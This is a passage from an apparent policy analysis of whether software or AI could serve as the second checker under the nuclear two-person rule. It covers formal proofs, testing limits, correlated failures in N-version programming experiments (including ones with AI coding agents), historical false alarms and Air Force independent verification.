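| Comparing codes | Accept only if every character matches | Mathematical proof, or a test of every case if there are few |
| Enforcing a sequence | Allow a step only after all the earlier ones | Mathematical proof |
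| Checking location | Unlock only if the part is in its assigned place | Proof of the logic and tests of the sensor |
| Checking timing | Accept two actions only within a set interval | Proof of the logic and tests of the clock |
| Recognizing a technician's action | Flag at least 99 percent of wrong steps under stated conditions | Trials with staged wrong steps |
| Judging whether a situation makes sense | Nobody can write one in full | Tests of particular cases only |

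Software should outperform people at tasks that require exactness. It compares the thousandth code the same way as the first, and a colleague who announces the answer too early cannot sway it. The Department of the Air Force already requires this kind of checking inside weapon systems. Software must check every bit of critical signals, which are the commands that ready a weapon for use or make it safe. It may pass a signal on only if every precondition holds. It should also track the weapon system's state and allow only permitted changes to it.

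Comparing Minot's tracking record with its schedule in 2007 would have been an exact task of this kind. But the result would have been reliable only if the record was accurate, so someone would still have had to check that the record matched the missiles.

Software that watches a technician work is harder to specify. A person can see that a colleague has picked up the wrong part, but nobody can define "the wrong part" in terms of pixel brightness. Developers instead use learned models, which are programs that find patterns in many labeled examples. The requirement then becomes statistical, such as a maximum share of wrong steps that the model may miss in a particular room with particular tools and lighting. Testers can stage ordinary mistakes fairly easily, but staged sabotage is less informative because they have to guess what a real insider would do.

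Learned models also fit the current rules badly. The Department of the Air Force wants all source code, including code that another program generated, to be intelligible and easy to audit, and accepts only a few established programming languages for new software. Most of a learned model's behavior comes from numerical weights, often billions of them, which an auditor cannot read as instructions. Such a model would probably fail certification if it controlled a critical signal, but it might be acceptable as an additional monitor that alerts a person.

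For the open-ended tasks, designers can list known warning signs, and software can check for each one they manage to define. People count on a sensible partner to notice the signs that designers cannot list because nobody has thought of them.

### The false attack of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike on its way. The same picture appeared at three other command posts, including the Pentagon's. At least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, but the president was not aboard.

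*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) repeats the popular version of the NORAD false alarm, in which a technician mistakenly loaded a training tape into a live computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. In its account, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation "was inexplicably transferred" to the regular warning display. NORAD investigated for four months but could not reproduce the failure. In a letter on the inquiry, which the National Security Archive has published, NORAD's commander left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

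The data looked right because somebody had designed them to resemble an attack. A program that checked the format of the messages, the number of missiles and the plausibility of their paths would probably have accepted them. Comparing the four command posts' screens would not have helped either, since they all showed the same simulation. The useful check would have been whether the data came from real sensors.

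People answered that question by contacting the radar sites, which were detecting no missiles. Wright adds that relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time, so officers were skeptical from the start. They may not have been skeptical enough, since a National Security Archive headline says NORAD concluded that an attack was under way eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. The episode is weak evidence that human judgment reliably catches what software misses, though it shows the value of a second source.

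A false alarm seven months later would have been much easier for software to catch. On June 3, 1980, a faulty chip began putting the digit 2 in place of some of the zeros in messages that gave the number of attacking missiles. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators, found that the command posts recognized the data as false within minutes, for three reasons:

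- the sensors had detected no missiles;
- the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack;
- different command posts were receiving different numbers.

A program could make the first and third of these comparisons exactly and the second at least roughly. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officer soon had to compare NORAD's warnings with data directly from the sensors before alerting bomber crews. NORAD added programs that traced each message through its preparation to confirm that the outgoing version matched the input data. It also set up a separate $16 million test facility to keep test data away from the live computers, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

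Each of these fixes added an exact requirement only after something unexpected had happened. Hart and Goldwater asked whether anyone could write checklists for every possible scenario, and whether officers' training balanced reliance on checklists with sound judgment. A program that replaced one of those officers could follow the checklist but couldn't exercise that judgment.

### What a mathematical proof establishes

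Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precisely stated requirement for every possible input. Suppose a program compares two six-digit codes one digit at a time, from first to last, and refuses as soon as two digits differ. If it gets past the first pair of digits, that pair matches. If all the pairs checked so far match and the program gets past the next one, that pair matches too. So if the program reaches the end and accepts, all six digits match.

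This short proof covers all trillion possible pairs of six-digit codes. Testing them all at a million pairs a second would take more than 11 days. With 30-digit codes, exhaustive testing would be impossible, but the proof would not get longer.

The proof shows only that the program accepts matching codes and no others. It would still hold if someone had issued the wrong code, or if the president had sent a genuine order because of a false warning. Similarly, even if NORAD had proved that its display software showed exactly what the data contained, the software would still have displayed a nonexistent attack in November 1979.

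A proof about a program also depends on the assumptions that the processor carries out instructions as its designers intended and that the memory keeps what the program stored there. To guard against memory errors, the Department of the Air Force requires memory that can correct one flipped bit and detect two. It also requires developers to choose bit patterns for internal commands so that two flipped bits cannot turn one valid command into another.

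In its manual, the department accepts analysis and inspection as generally suitable ways to show that software meets the rules, but warns that running the software is more likely to expose odd behavior, particularly in a complex system. The final verification must use the production software on hardware equivalent to the real hardware.

Until recently, proving a program correct could take specialists much longer than writing it. AI models can now draft many such proofs. Nobody has to trust the model, because a separate program called a proof checker checks every step and rejects any that does not follow. Developers may therefore be able to go beyond verifying a code comparison and prove things about much larger programs, such as one that controls the whole sequence of a maintenance job.

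Making proofs easier to produce does not solve the problem of writing the requirement, and it may make that problem easier to overlook. Suppose a model translates "allow no unauthorized step" into mathematical notation and leaves out a case. It could then write a valid proof that the program meets the faulty requirement, and the checker would accept it. People who know the weapon and the regulations would still have to check whether the formal requirement matched their intent. AI also cannot prove that a camera system recognizes every wrong act by a technician until someone defines a wrong act mathematically.

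### How much testing would be enough

Where nobody can supply a proof, developers have to rely on trials, and some of the Air Force's safety limits are far too strict for trials to confirm. The U.S. Air Force sets these limits on the probability that faults and failures will cause an accident:

| Event | Probability must be below |
|---|---|
| The system sends the prearm command inadvertently | 1 in 1 million per aircraft or other delivery vehicle, over the system's lifetime |
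| A missile's motor ignites accidentally | 1 in 10 million per missile, over the system's lifetime |
| A ground-launched missile goes through its programmed launch inadvertently | 1 in 1 trillion per missile, over the system's lifetime |
| The arming system fails after prearming but before launch or release | 1 in 10,000 per prearmed weapon |
| A weapon produces a nuclear yield without the signals or conditions unique to real use | 1 in 1 billion per weapon, over its time in the stockpile |

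These limits apply to equipment failures, not to misuse by people. The table's only entry for authorization, the function that coded locks control, is "not applicable". The Air Force therefore has no ready-made figure for the part of the process most similar to a partner's check of an order.

A simple calculation shows how many trials it takes to confirm a limit. Suppose a program fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials that a program with a failure rate of *p* would have no more than a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

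(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, the testers need about 3/*p* trials without a failure.

For a limit of one in a million, that means about three million trials, which would take 35 days at one a second. That is feasible for a program that compares codes. But the Air Force's one-in-a-million limit on the prearm command applies to a vehicle's whole time in service, so each trial would have to represent an entire service life. Testing the limit on inadvertent launch would take three trillion simulated missile lifetimes, or about 95,000 years even at one a second.

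If one trial fails and testers treat it as bad luck, the total needed to support the same one-in-a-million claim rises to about 4.7 million trials. If the developers fix the fault, strictly the count restarts from zero because the program has changed.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that somebody can recognize every wrong answer. Both assumptions are reasonable for code comparison but much weaker for a camera watching a technician. They fail for judging whether a situation makes sense, because a fair sample would have to include situations nobody has imagined.

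In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, because the testing would take far too long. They also examined reliability growth models, which predict how often a program will fail from its record of failures and repairs, and found that these models still require too much testing.

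Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that developers of the most critical software do not usually rigorously demonstrate that it is as dependable as it needs to be. A program might be that dependable, but nobody would know. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

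According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

These results mean that testing cannot show a program is nearly perfect, but a replacement for a human partner may not need to be. By the same calculation, catching all of about 300 staged wrong acts would show with 95 percent confidence that a checker misses fewer than one in 100. Catching all of about 3,000 would show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. That much testing is manageable, and no public source shows that human partners on nuclear teams are that reliable.

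The trials would have to consist of acts that the checker should stop. Ten thousand routine maintenance jobs without an incident would show that false refusals are rare, but they would provide almost no evidence about false acceptance if nobody had done anything wrong.

### Leveson's case against software

*An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) makes the most direct case for keeping software out of this work. Leveson, an MIT professor with nearly 40 years' experience in the safety of complex systems, credits the record of avoiding accidental detonation to simple mechanical devices and very conservative design by engineers who avoided software. She wants new nuclear command systems to use as little software as possible wherever hardware offers more assurance, and she would prohibit AI because nobody can establish that it is trustworthy enough.

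Her deeper argument is that many accidents happen when every part meets its requirements, while safety analysts traditionally look for parts that might fail and combine the probabilities of failure. Engineers believe that the Mars Polar Lander crashed because its landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was normal and expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as specified, and shut down the engines too early. Testing the legs and the software separately against their requirements would have found nothing wrong.

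In another of Leveson's examples, a Navy pilot in a planned test aimed a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead and fired. An antenna blocked the dummy's path, so the software chose a live missile in a better position. Apparently nobody involved knew the software could switch missiles. This happened even though the pilot had followed instructions and the software had worked as its designers intended.

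Leveson developed a method for finding such problems in advance by examining how the parts of a system control one another. Analysts applied it to the US missile defense system shortly before deployment. In a fictionalized version of their results, a command meant for a test could reach a live launcher during a short delay in updating its status. This closely resembles what happened in 1979, although no component in the example had malfunctioned.

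Her argument is strongest against a learned model that controls a critical step. Models have become far more capable since 2019, but greater capability does not by itself provide the assurance she found lacking. Her argument is weaker against a small program that compares codes and can do nothing except withhold approval. Engineers can prove that such a program meets its requirement, and could even build the comparison into a simple circuit.

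People who favor analyzable software, meaning software simple and well documented enough for others to examine thoroughly, would also cite Leveson's own paper. She praises the Space Shuttle's control software, which was complex for its time but had very few errors in flight, and credits detailed requirements, careful testing and close control by NASA. The National Research Council committee similarly believed that developers could widely adopt a more effective approach built on explicit claims. Leveson concedes that keeping software out of critical nuclear functions "will not be possible going forward". The two sides therefore disagree more about how simple the software must be than about whether to use it.

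The Department of the Air Force offers a design that meets many of her concerns. A small device sits between the main processor and a critical function. Its only job is to switch off all critical functions if it stops receiving a regular message that the processor is still working. Because the device is so simple, engineers can verify it thoroughly, which leaves them less to prove about the complicated software beside it.

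An automated partner for exact tasks could follow the same pattern, but its designers would still have to examine how it interacts with everything around it. The Air Force requires software to put commands that make a weapon safe ahead of all other messages. A code checker that delayed such a command could make the weapon more dangerous even while meeting its own requirement.

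## What it means for two checkers to fail together

Tests and proofs can show how often a single checker fails. The safety of a two-person team depends on how often both partners fail on the same occasion, because a wrong act goes ahead only if neither of them stops it. Two excellent checkers can still make a poor team if they tend to miss the same acts.

### Independence, correlation and common causes

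Two failures are statistically independent if knowing about one does not change the probability of the other. Suppose an officer has just missed a wrong act. If the officer and a program fail independently, the program is no more likely to miss that act than any other. For any two checkers, A and B:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

Under independence, the last term is simply B's ordinary miss rate.

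Two checkers' failures are correlated if they happen together more often than they would if they were independent. A single fault or event can make both checkers fail, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, two technicians might learn the same wrong step from a misprint in a manual. Failures can also be correlated without a common cause. Two students who have never met are both more likely to get a hard exam question wrong than an easy one, so they tend to miss the same questions.

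Organizational independence means that separate teams, companies or agencies built or run the checkers. In their research review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) warn that people use "independent" loosely for both ideas. They distinguish between differences in how teams work, in the programs the teams write, and in when those programs fail. A wrong act gets past both checkers if they fail at the same time, which can happen even when the teams are separate.

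Separation can also do harm. Boeing decided against separately written versions of the flight software for its 777 airliner because writing them separately would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps engineers catch errors in the requirements, which would otherwise affect every version.

### What a small shared cause does

Suppose two checkers each miss one wrong act in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same act one time in a million:

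1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Suppose each checker misses one act in 1,000, and a tenth of those misses have a cause that affects both checkers. The shared cause makes both miss one act in 10,000. Each also misses nine acts in 10,000 for reasons of its own, but these misses coincide less than once in a million acts. Both checkers therefore miss about one act in 10,000, a hundred times the rate expected if all their misses were independent.

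The second checker is still useful, because one checker alone would let through ten times as many wrong acts. But most ordinary improvements to either checker would not reduce the number that get past both. If engineers eliminated every miss that the checkers did not share, both would still miss one act in 10,000. Halving the shared misses would nearly halve that rate.

Correlation does, however, reduce false refusals. Suppose either partner can stop an act, and each wrongly refuses one correct act in 1,000. Independent partners would together block almost two correct acts in 1,000, while partners who always refused the same acts would block only one. A commander who chose a partner for being different would have to accept somewhat more false refusals.

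Assuming that two checkers fail independently greatly reduces the testing they need. About 3,000 trials of each checker can support a limit of one miss in 1,000, and if the misses are independent, the same trials also support a limit of roughly one in a million for the pair. Without that assumption, testers would need three million trials of the pair together to support the same limit. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli reject the assumption for extremely reliable software. They argue that experiments cannot confirm independence at such low failure rates and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it.

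### Why hard cases defeat both checkers

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why two checkers can fail together even if their makers have no contact and no single fault affects both. They imagined all the programs that programmers might write to the same specification, and defined θ(*x*) as the proportion that would fail on input *x*. Later researchers called this the difficulty of the input. The same idea applies to any checker and any case it judges.

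Suppose someone picks two checkers at random. On a particular case *x*, knowing that one has failed gives no further information about the other, so the chance that both fail is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the cases that arise in use gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average, and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how widely difficulty varies from case to case. If the checkers failed independently, they would both fail at a rate equal to the squared average. A variance is never negative, so the true rate is at least that high, and it equals the squared average only if every case is equally hard.

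For example, suppose 1 percent of wrong acts are hard to spot, and each checker misses 10 percent of those and none of the rest. The calculation then goes as follows:

- The average miss rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.
- The squared average is 0.000001, or one in a million.
- The variance is 0.01 × 0.1² − 0.000001 = 0.000099.
- The chance that both miss is 0.000001 + 0.000099 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

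The result is almost the same as in the example with a shared cause, but here an investigator would find no single fault behind the joint failures. A's miss is evidence that the act was a hard one, so the chance that B will also miss it rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten.

A low failure rate is therefore no evidence of independence, as Eckhardt and Lee pointed out. To show how much assuming independence can mislead, they invented a population of programs that failed on an average of two in 10,000 inputs and whose answers would be combined by majority vote. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion. Once the calculation allowed for the fact that some inputs are harder than others, it took seventeen.

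They also found that adding voters can make a system worse. If more than half of all possible programs would fail on some input, a larger vote is more likely to produce a wrong majority on that input. The two-person rule avoids this problem because one refusal is enough to stop the act. An extra checker with a veto cannot let more wrong acts through unless it makes the other checkers careless.

The formula describes an average over many possible pairs, so it cannot predict how a given pair will perform. Two programs might happen to fail on entirely different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues add that nobody is likely to know how difficult each input is in a real project, because measuring this would require many separately written versions of the same program. Designers therefore have a strong reason not to assume independence, but they still have to measure how often their own checkers fail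 together.

### Partners with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the same cases are hard for every checker. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption by allowing developers to use different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties for methods A and B, then:

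P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, negative when they tend to be easy for the other, and zero when there is no tendency either way. When it is negative, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose officers miss 10 percent of the acts that are hard for them, which make up 1 percent of all wrong acts. Suppose a program also misses 10 percent of its own hard acts, which make up 1 percent of the total as well, and that neither misses anything else. The result depends on how much the two sets of hard acts overlap:

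| Officers' hard acts that are also hard for the program | How often both miss |
|---|---|
| All of them | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half of them | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 percent, the overlap expected by chance | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| None | Never |

The best argument for a machine partner is that it may differ from a launch officer more than a second officer would. Two officers have had the same training, work the same long shifts, expect the same routine and answer to the same commanders. A program does not get tired or defer to rank, and a person might easily notice some of its mistakes, such as one caused by a broken sensor.

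The program could be less reliable than the officer it replaced and still be a better partner. Suppose it misses one wrong act in 50, which is 20 times the officers' rate, but is no more likely to miss the acts that officers find hard. An officer and this program would both miss one wrong act in 50,000, while two officers who find the same acts hard would both miss one in 10,000.

A program that is more reliable on its own can also be a worse partner. Suppose another program misses a fifth of the acts that officers find hard and catches everything else. It misses only one wrong act in 500, so it is ten times as reliable as the first program. But when it works with an officer, both miss one wrong act in 5,000, twice the rate for two officers. A program's overall score is therefore a poor measure of its value as a partner, which depends on how it performs on the acts that officers miss.

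Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. They suggested that doing better than independence might prove "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity". They were more confident that using two different methods is better than using one method twice, if the methods are equally reliable, because they are unlikely to have exactly the same weaknesses.

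They were also cautious about safety systems whose channels measure different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Different sensors are less likely to fail together, but the people who design each channel's processing may still make similar mistakes.

A machine partner could have the same problem. In the false alarm of November 1979, a person and a computer would both have been examining the same simulated attack, however differently they work. And a programmer who worked from the officers' own checklist would copy any mistake in it into the software.

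### Twenty-seven programs for one task

By the 1980s, engineers had put separately written programs into several safety systems, hoping the programs would rarely fail together. Two programs controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. This resembles the two-person rule. However, a stopped train is usually safe, while a military commander would regard a blocked launch order as a serious failure.

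A more ambitious version of the idea, N-version programming, has several teams write the same program separately and then takes the majority answer. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, doubted that such programs would fail independently. (Leveson is the engineer who later argued for keeping software out of critical nuclear functions.) Their paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, described the first experiment designed to test the assumption rigorously.

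The researchers chose a simplified missile defense task. Each program had to read radar data, decide whether an object was a threat, and signal whether to launch an interceptor. Nine students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine each wrote a version in Pascal. All 27 students worked from the same specification, which the researchers had corrected after problems in an earlier experiment. The students could consult any reference book but not discuss the project with one another.

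Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging. The finished program then had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers used a different set of tests for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases, which took from May to September 1984 on 15 computers. They compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a case if it crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference program's. They estimated that a million such cases represented about 20 years of real use, because most radar scans show nothing unusual.

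Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the cases. But on 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together:

| Programs that failed on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the failures had been independent, about 127 such cases would have occurred, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was about 100 standard deviations higher, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

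Programmers who worked far apart still wrote programs that failed on the same cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. Given how often each program failed, chance alone would have produced less than one shared failure on average.

The researchers found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. One shared fault occurred in checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Students could check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is between the other two and zero if it is at one end. More than one student forgot one of these possibilities. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, because the programs used the faulty check differently, but the first program failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp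 of geometry rather than an unclear specification.

The published counts also let us calculate failure rates for pairs of programs, which resemble the two-person rule more closely than a majority vote does. On average, a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and a pair failed together on about 13. If the programs had failed independently, a pair would have failed together on roughly one case in three million, so joint failures were about 36 times as frequent as independence would imply. Even so, a second program with the power to refuse would have stopped about 98 percent of an average program's failures.

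Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, but only for this one task, and they did not claim that N-version programming was useless. They also acknowledged that their programs, which had at most about 1,000 lines, were much smaller than most real systems. On average, groups of three programs that voted failed about 17 times less often than single programs, but Littlewood and colleagues note that some of these groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

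### The dispute over the result

The experiment angered some supporters of N-version programming. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students argued that better methods would have removed most of the shared faults. Avizienis dismissed the work as a "casual programming process" carried out by classroom programmers. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

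The critics also thought that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the acceptance tests only confirmed that a program was good enough for the experiment. Their evidence of quality was that the programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates.

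Another complaint was that a six-page specification for a small program left little room for different solutions. UCLA's latest study had used a 64-page specification. Knight and Leveson answered that much of the extra length prescribed algorithms, which would make the programs more alike. Their own specification described what the program had to do and left the method to the students.

The critics' most important claim was that the UCLA study had produced a different result. Its six programs, each in a different language, had very few identical faults. But Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence. Counting identical faults doesn't test for it, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs had sometimes done this, as Eckhardt and Lee's model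 would predict. The UCLA team also ran only 1,000 cases of simulated use, and a program as reliable as the average one from Virginia and Irvine would have had about an even chance of passing them all.

The objection that the programmers were students is harder to dismiss, although the UCLA study used students too. Shape of Code notes that programs in later experiments had much lower error rates, and suggests that inexperience explains the difference. Inexperience would affect how often the programs failed, but not necessarily whether they failed together. The most experienced real-time programmer in the 1984 experiment made several of the same mistakes as other participants.

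The best answer to the critics came from a later study led by David Eckhardt of NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions of a program, and the researchers ran them on 921,000 cases. According to Knight and Leveson, the NASA team used a development method close to UCLA's and also found that the versions did not fail independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. Voting still helped, since single programs failed in about 60 of every 10,000 cases on average, and groups of three failed in about 2.

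### Repeating the experiment with AI programmers

AI-written code has revived interest in the question because a developer can now obtain dozens of versions of a program without hiring dozens of teams. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1984 experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software. They gave the original specification to agents from five product lines, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

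Most of the accepted programs were excellent, and 27 never failed in a million cases. But on 429 cases, two or more programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake. The task required the smallest circle containing three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

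Using a different language or product often did not prevent two programs from failing together. Researchers compared 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs had failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same cases.

Ron and colleagues consider their results strong evidence for N-version programming, because groups of three programs that voted failed on an average of 131 cases, compared with 387 for single programs. But one very poor program caused more than half of the single-program failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. Voting did much less to correct the shared mistake, since two programs that had made it could outvote one that had not.

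Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 AI models, many of them small or old, write programs for 224 problems. They then compared the improvement from voting among three programs with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. When one model had written all three programs, voting achieved 27 percent of the expected improvement. Using at least two different models raised this to 44 percent, while changing the programming language or the wording of the request made much less difference.

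These results support Littlewood and Miller's advice to use different methods, but the AI models were not different enough for their failures to be close to independent. Even the best combination of two models was slightly less reliable than the best model alone. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a program had to accept. Nuclear checkers would mostly check routine acts, so averaging over their ordinary work could make two of them look more independent than they would be in an unusual situation.

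## Whether checkers from the same institution share their errors

The Air Force would train the launch officer, approve the program's requirements and decide which threats both should guard against. If it got one of those things wrong, it could build the same mistake into both checkers, even though an officer and a program work so differently that they seem likely to miss different things.

### How one mistake can reach both checkers

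The simplest way for two checkers to share an error is to rely on the same manual. If the manual leaves out a maintenance step, software based on it will not stop a technician who skips that step. Neither will a partner trained from it, unless the partner notices that the job makes no sense without the step. A program that only compares actions with a list could not notice that.

Writing the requirement in two formal languages reduces shared errors slightly. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested this with AI models that translated written programming tasks into formal specifications, which state mathematically what a program should do. When two specifications in the same language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way about 25 percent of the time on one set of tasks and 10 percent on another. Using two languages lowered these rates to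 22 and 6 percent. A second language can expose a misreading of the requirement, but both translations will repeat a mistake in the original text.

Two checkers can also share assumptions about the threat. The Department of the Air Force relies on a document called the stockpile-to-target sequence, which describes the normal and abnormal conditions that a weapon may meet between storage and use. Developers design for those conditions, and independent testers must base their test data on them. If the document left out a condition, developers and testers would probably both overlook it. Similarly, if planners considered only a lone insider, they might prepare neither human partners nor software for several people working together.

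Tools can introduce errors that no programmer wrote. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. If it mistranslates a certain expression, two teams that use it can produce programs with the same fault, even if they have never met. An officer and a program can also share a tool, such as a sensor that sends data to both the program and the officer's screen.

Learned models may share errors because they were trained on the same data. Real unauthorized acts are very rare, so engineers would probably train a model that watches technicians on recordings of staged mistakes. Two contractors might design quite different models but train them on the same Air Force recordings. If nobody in the recordings made a particular mistake, both models could miss it. Human partners who had trained with the same recordings might miss it as well.

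Incentives can also cause shared errors, though less directly. A commander under pressure to finish maintenance on time might encourage technicians not to delay a job over small doubts and ask engineers to make the software less sensitive. Both checkers would then let more doubtful acts through, even though neither had a technical fault. At Malmstrom, a demand for perfect test scores pushed many officers toward the same misconduct.

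Checks that use different methods can still share errors when they depend on the same institution. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Certification* (1996), a chapter of an older safety manual, required inspectors to confirm in three ways that a test unit built to resemble a warhead was not a real weapon. They had to examine its tamper seals, look for deliberate differences such as engraved markings, and measure its radiation. A wrong serial number in a list would not change a radiation reading, so the methods protected well against an isolated mistake. In joint tests, however, the Department of Energy supplied the test units, seals, information about the differences and radiation detectors, so the methods would have protected less well against poor training or supervision across that department.

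### How the Air Force separates developers from verifiers

The Air Force's main protection against shared software errors is independent verification, in which an organization separate from the developer examines the software. The Department of the Air Force has three levels of review for nuclear software. At the lowest level, developers may retest their own changes if these are unlikely to affect nuclear functions. The middle level requires a separate organization to confirm that the software does what it should. The strictest level, called a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, also requires that organization to make sure the software does nothing else that could endanger nuclear safety, and to look for faults introduced on purpose.

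Many automated partners would need the strictest review, which covers software that initiates, validates or can alter a critical signal. Entering a permissive action link code counts as a critical signal, so a program that decided whether such a code was valid would need this review.

Security software that helps people protect a weapon normally gets the middle level, while software that protects one without people gets the strictest, unless the National Security Agency or another approved agency has already certified it. Removing the last person from a monitored area could therefore raise the standard for the monitoring software even if the program stayed the same.

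Under the strictest review, the verifying organization must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. The two cannot belong to the same company or government organization. The developer cannot take on a former member of the verifying team for at least three years or the length of the latest software release cycle, whichever is longer. A contractor may still employ that person on a different program.

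The verifiers must write their own requirements and procedures for finding sabotage and unintended actions. The program office, which manages the weapon system, may show them the developer's versions only after they have done so. This sequence helps prevent the priming that was common in hospital double checks.

The verifiers must also keep their methods from the developer. They sign nondisclosure agreements, and their fault reports should not reveal which test found a fault. Otherwise developers could, perhaps unintentionally, write software that passes the known tests but fails elsewhere. If a fault looks deliberate, the verifiers must report it directly to the Air Force Safety Center, which oversees certification, so the report does not have to go through the office trying to get the software into service.

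Many software companies use continuous delivery, which means releasing frequent updates after automated testing. The Department of the Air Force forbids this for critical nuclear software because it would bypass the independent verifiers.

### What developers and verifiers still share

The three-year rule delays verifiers who want to join the developer, but not the developer's staff who want to become verifiers. It therefore does more to keep the tests secret than to make the verifiers independent. A verifier who came from the developer would know the software well, but might still hold the developer's beliefs about which parts were safe.

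Both organizations also start from the same requirements. The verifiers derive their main objectives from a certification plan for the weapon system, and the objectives may be identical to the plan's requirements. The verifiers must show that they have covered everything in the plan, but that does not show the plan is complete. The search for unintended actions offers some protection because it goes beyond confirming the listed functions.

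The verifiers must obtain their own copies of the development tools from the original suppliers, but these should be the same tools the developer uses. At the end of the review, they compile the source code themselves and compare the result, bit for bit, with the program the developer delivered. A match is good evidence that the delivered program came from the code they examined. But if the compiler had a fault, both compiled programs would contain the resulting error and would still match.

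Using a different compiler would reduce this risk, but two compilers usually produce different instructions from the same source code, so the exact comparison would no longer work. The Air Force has chosen to keep the comparison rather than use different compilers. It does not certify compilers, though it expects developers to use mature ones from reputable suppliers. The verifiers also run the finished software on hardware equivalent to the operational hardware, where they may notice a compiler's mistake through its effects.

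Within the government, the two organizations' separate managers can ultimately report to the same agency head or the same commander of a major command, one of the Air Force's largest divisions. The program office also chooses both organizations, although the Safety Center must approve the verifier. A verifier that hopes for more work from the same office has some reason not to raise too many problems.

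The Safety Center is itself part of the Air Force. It is responsible for the software manual, decides which requirements apply, approves the verifiers' plans and judges whether the program complies. In 1996 the Department of Defense already required each military service to arrange independent analyses of its own nuclear weapon systems and then certify those systems. Officials outside the service reviewed the safety rules, but the service set the design criteria.

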